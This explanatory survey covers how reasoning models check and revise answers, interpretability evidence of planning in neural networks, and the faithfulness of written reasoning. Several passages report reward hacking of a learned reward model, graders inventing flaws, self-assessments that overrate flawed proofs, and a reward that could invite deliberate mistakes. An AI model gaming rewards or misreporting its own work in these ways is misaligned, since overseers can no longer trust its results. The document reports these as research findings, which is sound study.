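Here rᵢ is the reward for response i. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

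The reward is for the final answer, not for any individual step. A response that stops at a draft answer of £48 gets nothing, but one that goes on to check the draft and correct it to £50 gets the full reward. If responses with checks end in the right answer more often, training makes checking more common.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work.

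DeepSeek's best-known example comes from a problem with nested square roots. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment" and returns to the original equation. The published extract omits part of the response, but the algebra shown before the restart is correct, and the new attempt begins with the same steps. The extract is therefore good evidence that the model had learned to restart, but not that it had detected a mistake.

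Reinforcement learning may also have made an existing behavior, checking answers, more frequent. DeepSeek notes that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of its early responses may already have included checks.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

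They also used learned reward models to judge general tasks such as writing, but not reasoning problems, because the model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model. In one run with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

### Three ways to catch a wrong answer

A model can write several drafts and choose one, revise its own answer without outside feedback (intrinsic self-correction), or submit the answer to an external check.

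| Method | Example | Is it an internal test? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts | Write ten answers and take the most common one | Not with a simple vote; yes, if the model works out what each draft would lead to and chooses on that basis |
| Intrinsic self-correction | Reread an answer and revise it | Yes, if a check of what the answer leads to decides whether it changes |
| External check | Run a program on test cases | No, because something outside the model does the testing |

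A majority vote has candidates and drops some of them, but it only counts how often each appears.

External checks are usually more reliable because they don't depend on the model's judgement. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question, so if a model translates the question wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

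A model can combine these methods, for example by predicting that its program will fail a test and fixing the program before running it. Training can also turn external checking into self-checking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by having its answers checked against an answer key, but after training it has to check its own answers.

### Why early models made their answers worse

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction in four models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review. The table gives accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

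| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | After two unaided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The middle column follows the method of earlier studies that reported large gains. Those studies checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions once an answer was right, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

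This leak can raise scores even if the model cannot find mistakes. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 got 75.8% right at first and then made two random guesses among the four remaining options on each question it missed, it would correct half of its wrong answers and reach 87.9%. Its actual score with the answer key was 89.7%.

Without the answer key, the models had to determine whether to change an answer. GPT-3.5 left about three quarters of its maths answers unchanged, but its changes more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Llama-2's maths accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

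Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains from revision came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using a given list of concepts, but only the revision prompt explained the requirements fully. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Having several copies of a model debate an answer raised accuracy, but voting raised it more for the same number of responses. With nine responses per maths problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and voting reached 88.2%.

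*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction does work if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word. These conditions may help, but they can't fully explain the difference in results. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 and told the models that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and accuracy still fell.

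### How good a checker has to be

Suppose a model drafts answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. A checker then approves or rejects each answer, and the model switches the rejected ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 draft answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A checker that judges 80% of each kind correctly rejects 32 wrong answers, which are then corrected, and 12 right answers, which are replaced with wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. A checker that judges only 55% of each kind correctly leads to 22 corrections and 27 new errors, so accuracy falls to 55%, even though the checker does better than chance.

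If 60% of drafts are right, a checker that approves everything is also right 60% of the time. To be useful, a checker has to be right more often than the drafter. Better drafters are also harder to help. If 95% of drafts were right, a checker that was right 80% of the time would lower accuracy to 80%.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the checker and the drafter make the same mistakes.

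| Checker | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 80% reliable | 32 | 12 | 80% |
| 55% reliable | 22 | 27 | 55% |
| 80% reliable in general, but misses 30 of this drafter's 40 mistakes | 10 | 12 | 58% |

The last checker might be the same model that wrote the drafts. If that model wrongly adds 20% to reverse a 20% discount, it will approve £48 instead of £50 as the original price of a shirt on sale for £40, even if it is good at finding other mistakes.

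When a question has more than two possible answers, the draft that replaces a wrong one may also be wrong. If the new draft is right half the time, the 80% checker fixes 16 answers and spoils 6, raising accuracy to 70% instead of 80%, while the 55% checker still lowers accuracy.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that covers all these cases:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × R − a × H

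Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is 95% and H is 2%, R must be at least 38% to keep accuracy from falling.

Checking is often easier than drafting. For example, it's easier to test whether given values satisfy a long list of equations than to find those values. Facts are different, because a model that misremembers a date has no calculation to check it with. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that an earlier study found no advantage for checking on one set of factual questions, and that in some other tasks models are better at producing answers than at checking them.

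### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) set out to teach Google's Gemini models to correct their answers without outside feedback. Before this training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for a mistake in its answer lowered its accuracy on competition maths problems from 52.6% to 41.4%.

The researchers first trained the model on examples of successful corrections. One version learned to leave its answers unchanged, and its accuracy was 55.0% both before and after revision. Another got better at fixing a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at fixing the new ones it made as training changed it.

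Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either. A model can earn the same reward by making its first answer as good as possible and never changing it. The method that worked, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

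bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer adds a bonus of 2, changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 2, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong gets neither.

In principle, the bonus could teach a model to make mistakes on purpose. A wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 3 (0 + 1 + a bonus of 2), while two right answers would earn only 2. This doesn't seem to have happened, since first attempts were 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus.

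The table gives repaired and spoiled answers as a share of all problems. The programming tests used an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

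Training changed the effect of revision on the model's maths accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone, and became only slightly better at correcting wrong answers.

One repaired answer shows how this can work. The task was to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n itself leaves a remainder of 2. The model first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, then divided 24 by 7 and got the right answer, 3. Its output never identified the error in the first answer, so this may have been a better second draft rather than a test of the first.

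### Training a model to grade proofs

In mathematics, a model rewarded for correct final answers can reach them by faulty reasoning, and a proof often has no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language.

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A grader model then learned to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 minus the size of its error. But the grader could correctly give a proof 0 and earn full reward even if it had invented the flaws it listed. A second grader was therefore trained to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. Using this feedback to train the first grader raised the average quality of its analyses, as scored by the second grader, from 0.85 to 0.96.

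The model that wrote the proofs also had to learn to judge them. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if it gives the proof full marks, but 0.24 if it gives the proof 0 and explains the flaws well. A perfect proof with an accurate and well-explained assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes, but it still gets some for reporting flaws it can't fix.

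For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and generated 64 assessments of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, using the assessments that identified flaws, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. Repeated assessments, like repeated attempts at a problem, help only if the model sometimes succeeds, so they don't expose flaws that it always misses.

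Human experts graded the model's proofs, so the scores don't depend on its own grader. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This is strong evidence that training can give a model reliable internal checks, at least for competition mathematics. These results required thousands of assessments per problem, though.

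### Repaired and spoiled answers in 2026

By 2026, asking a model to revise its answer no longer usually made the answer worse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families and found that self-correction raised accuracy on every set of tasks in the pooled results. The table shows some of these task sets. In SAT problems, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems.

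| Model | Task | First answer | Revised answer | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, open questions | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
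| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

The gains were largest on SAT, where a model can check an answer one condition at a time. Across BBEH problem types, gains also tended to be larger where answers were easier to check.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, its score improved, but it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Only 2.5% of its answers were right both times, compared with about 1.5% if the second answer had been unrelated to the first, so most of the revision looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. In the word game Codenames, the same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns instead of testing it, and its score fell.

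Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the study, gained little. It had fewer mistakes to repair, and it may already have corrected the easy ones while writing its first answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's similar finding that weaker models repair a larger share of their own errors because stronger models make deeper errors. Newer models may do better.

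Zhang's results for 29 open models are less encouraging. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions. Even when revision raises accuracy a lot, it can spoil many correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths problems by correcting 381 wrong answers, but it also spoiled 44 answers, 19% of those it had first got right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model that started at 92%, corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31.

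One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained a small program to decide when to revise, using signs such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But the program can block useful revisions. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the program left it at 56.1%.

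A model's own revisions can also help train it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on logic puzzles, using answers the models had checked and revised themselves. A model with 12 billion parameters reached 52.8% accuracy this way, close to the 53.6% it reached when the researchers used the true answers to select its training data. A model with 1 billion parameters did worse with revision than with a simple check.

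### Knowing when not to answer

A model that can tell when it is probably wrong could also decline to answer. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual recall which, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives models no search tools or documents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

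A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%. If it had guessed wrongly on those 30 instead of declining, the rate would be 100%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen during the year from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not directly comparable. On the revised test, GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

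Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right at its highest setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, that share was only 4% at some settings. Leading models therefore differ greatly in how often they guess, and knowing more facts doesn't make a model better at declining questions it can't answer.

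A low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, 8%. A model with a high rate may also have some internal signal of uncertainty but answer anyway, especially if its training rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones more than declining to answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy reward, for example, gave nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing could raise the reward but not lower it.

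## Evidence of planning inside neural networks

A network trained to choose good actions may learn to look ahead even if its designers gave it no world model or search algorithm. Behavioural tests like those in the small maze can't settle whether it does, so researchers have to examine its internal activity.

### Reading information and changing it

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the layer's activity. Researchers train a probe to read one piece of information from this list, such as whether an agent will turn left or right. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score:

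score = wₖ · g

Here g is the network's activity and wₖ is the list of weights the probe has learned for answer k. For each answer, the probe multiplies each number in g by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. If the activity is (2, −1) and the weights are (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, the scores are 2 and −1, so the probe picks left.

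A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't plan. The probe may compute the answer itself from information about the input, so researchers also train probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights and compare the results. The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although producing them takes no planning.

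Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing its activity while it runs and checking whether its choice changes. They can set some of the numbers in that activity to zero (ablation), copy in numbers from a run on a different input (activation patching), or add a chosen list of numbers (steering). Suppose a network stores its next turn in two places but uses only one. A probe will work equally well on both, but changing the unused copy won't affect the turn.

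If changing a network's internal activity changes its behavior, then that activity affects the behavior, but it isn't necessarily a prediction. Even in a pure reflex, some activity represents "turn left", and changing it changes the turn. The evidence for planning is stronger when the activity represents a later step and changing it alters an earlier choice.

### A box-pushing agent that learned to plan

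In *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free design for such games, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version in the studies below has three layers, and each stores numbers for every square of the board. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It isn't trained to predict the next board.

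DRC agents outperform MuZero at *Sokoban* and solve more levels when they get extra time before moving. A planner would behave like this, but so might an agent with many good rules of thumb.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied the internals of one of these agents. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The simplest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square, yet they did far better than probes given the same square of the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent seems to store its plans for each square in that square's own numbers.

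When the answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the agent first planned an obvious route that would not have worked, then replaced it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan decoded by the probes matched the agent's later actions more and more closely. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

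The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box a short way or a long way to a target. Normally it takes the short way. To change this, they added a probe's weights to the activity at certain squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

This pushes the network towards representing answer k at that square. They added "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these results with those from adding the weights of random, untrained probes.

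| Layer | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, random probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results for walking varied widely between probes, so the last layer's results for pushing give the clearest comparison. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, yet the agent usually followed the rest of it and solved the level. In the examples they show, the plan in the agent's activity also changed to the long route.

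Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how such an agent makes its plan and found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's layers consist of channels, each of which holds one number per square. In some channels, a high number means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it in a particular direction, such as right. Other channels represent the direction of the agent's own steps in the same way. When the researchers erased what these two kinds of channels, 59 in total, had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

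The network's weights extend each path square by square in the direction of movement. They therefore encode where a push leads, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two routes for a box are about equally good, the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. Removing the connections responsible for this left both routes active.

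The agent prefers short routes because they join up sooner. If paths grow by one square per tick from each end, a six-square route is complete after three ticks and a ten-square route after five, by which time the agent has probably chosen the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other agents they trained separately.

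Changing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than using probes. For the agent's own steps, direct changes produced the intended action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. The probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of such an agent, helps explain why extra time is useful. The agent often delays for a few steps before it starts pushing the boxes, and its plan changes faster during the delay.

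The *Sokoban* agent meets all four requirements for an internal test. It forms competing routes, works out where each push would take a box, drops routes that run into obstacles, and acts on the one that remains. No one programmed it to do this, but its architecture helped by giving every square its own numbers and repeating the computation before each move. Researchers have less evidence about networks without these features, but Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more ordinary network trained on *Sokoban*.

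### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally uses tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its network without the search. The network receives a position and assigns each legal move a probability. Like the *Sokoban* agent, it keeps separate numbers for each square.

The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not. Each has a single best line of play: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move, which they call the third move. They also altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the same move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the altered position.

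Copying in the activity for the square where the third move would land strongly affected the first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the one the researchers had altered and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

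One connection in the network often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

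This is the stronger kind of evidence, because information about a later move affects an earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. It may follow only one, so the results are good evidence that it predicts later moves, but not that it chooses between candidate lines. The puzzles were also unusually difficult and often involved sacrificing a piece, so the network may look ahead less in ordinary positions.

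Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can also look ahead correctly and then play the wrong move. They applied its output stage after each layer to see which move it would choose at that point. In 8,648 puzzles selected in a similar way to Jenner's, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did in the final output. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles to those on solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

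The later layers seem to bias the network toward safe play. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered it away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So the network sometimes fails the requirement that its action depend on the result of the test, like the driver who predicts a traffic jam but takes the motorway anyway.

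The network can also estimate who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it had chosen, so trying both moves and comparing the ratings would have favoured the right one.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, but to finish a rhyming couplet, it has to end the second line with a rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They broke the model's activity into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word.

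Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line changed to "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned end words in only about half of the poems they examined.

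Later studies of openly available models divide this behaviour into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a word before reaching it, and this representation helps cause the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also influences the words leading up to it, as when the model writes "like a starving" to lead into "rabbit".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report that 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters plan their rhymes ahead. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines with two different rhymes, then added 1.5 times this difference at a single point near the end of the first line. Gemma2 9B, for example, first wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards a rhyme in "-ight". They also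 removed the last word of such lines and hid the first line. The models still filled in a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading towards it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found much less evidence of planning. They used probes and activation patching on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. Replacing that activity produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. These two models instead rely on the last word of the first line throughout. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a model plans at the line break.

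The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues steered each model at whichever point worked best, which could be the last word of the first line. Changing the activity there may only give the model a different word to rhyme with, so it doesn't show that the model had already chosen an ending.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found forward planning in couplets but little backward planning. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme often changed the ending and some of the words before it. But the new words before the ending did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did.

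Researchers found clearer planning over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually gets this right. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the word the model planned to write affected the word before it.

Planning also seems to be short-range when models write out their reasoning, according to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which used probes.

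None of the rhyme studies shows a complete internal test. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate rhyme words, and changing them changed what it wrote. But there is no evidence that it predicted the line each word would lead to and dropped "habit" because of that prediction. It may have picked a word that rhymed and then written towards it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models can also encode correct continuations they do not choose. The models held about 1.5 to 7.6 times as much information about these continuations as about unrelated decoys. This is further evidence that models form several candidates, but it does not show that they test them.

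### A proof that general agents contain a world model

Richens and colleagues proved that researchers can recover a world model from a sufficiently general agent by looking only at its choices, without any access to its internal activity. The proof assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other
- the rules don't change, and the agent can observe the state fully
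- the agent has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances
- for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11-step goals and 0.07 for one that can handle 101-step goals. Agents that pursue longer goals therefore need more accurate models, even if they often fail at those goals.

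The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a button opens a door. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 presses or more than k times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If it chooses "more than k" when k is 20 but "at most k" when k is 40, the probability that a press opens the door is probably between 20% and 40%. Trying more values of k narrows the range.

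Experiments also tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the proof's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Another proof shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. Partial observation limits what researchers can recover. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, its best choices do not depend on the probabilities, so researchers can't infer them from its behaviour.

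Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. For example, an agent could choose its actions from an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and situation. The table would contain enough information to build an accurate world model, and a researcher could recover the probability that the button opens the door by looking up enough entries. But the agent looks up only one entry at a time. It does not form candidates or predict what they would lead to, so its choices are learned reflexes.

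### Good predictions without the right structure

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in directions for Manhattan taxi rides. Nearly 100% of the models' top predictions were legal turns. The models usually found the shortest route between two points, and their activity seemed to encode the taxi's location.

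The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied. It did not look much like Manhattan, with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers added detours.

Checking whether a model makes legal moves is a weak test of its world model. In one simple game, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test, for navigation, is to compare two routes that end at the same junction. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations from both.

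These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies only to agents that do well on every goal in a wide range. The taxi models did not meet this condition, because they failed when they had to take a different route.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that accurately predicted planets' orbits, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's laws, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems they used. In the board game Othello, another model tended to group positions by their legal moves instead of by where the pieces were.

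This method tests what a model readily uses when it learns something new, which a probe cannot show. But a model might contain information about forces that the extra training did not reveal. The models tested were also specialised, each trained on one kind of sequence, so the results are weak evidence about what larger models with broader training have learned.

The taxi and orbit studies provide no evidence of internal tests. Their models predicted sequences well, but neither study found that its model compared alternatives before choosing one. Adding a search would not fix the taxi model's map. A planner that ran rollouts on that map could meet all four requirements for an internal test and still choose a route that includes a nonexistent street.

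## Whether written reasoning does the work it shows

Researchers have to dig a *Sokoban* agent's plan out of its internal activity. A reasoning model seems to make this unnecessary, because it writes down its drafts and checks. In the earlier shirt example, it drafts £48, predicts a sale price of £38.40 instead of £40, and switches to £50. A model could produce this text in any of three situations:

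- **The text performs the test.** The model gives up £48 because of the £38.40 it has just written.
- **The answer is already settled.** The model would have answered £50 anyway, and the draft and check have no effect.
- **The text helps, but its content doesn't matter.** Each extra token gives the network more computation, and a row of dots might have worked as well.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They can test this by cutting or altering the text, planting a hint to see whether the model mentions it, or trying to read the answer from the model's activity before the reasoning ends.

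### Cutting and altering the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model's reasoning was about four sentences long. They cut it off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately, to see whether the remaining sentences changed its answer.

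The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one question, 30% of people own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of all people own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight sets. In the last two columns, 0 means the change never affects the answer, and higher values mean it affects the answer more often.

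| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three of the easier sets. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer without improving accuracy much. Reasoning also made less difference to larger models. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, probably because the largest could answer more questions without reasoning.

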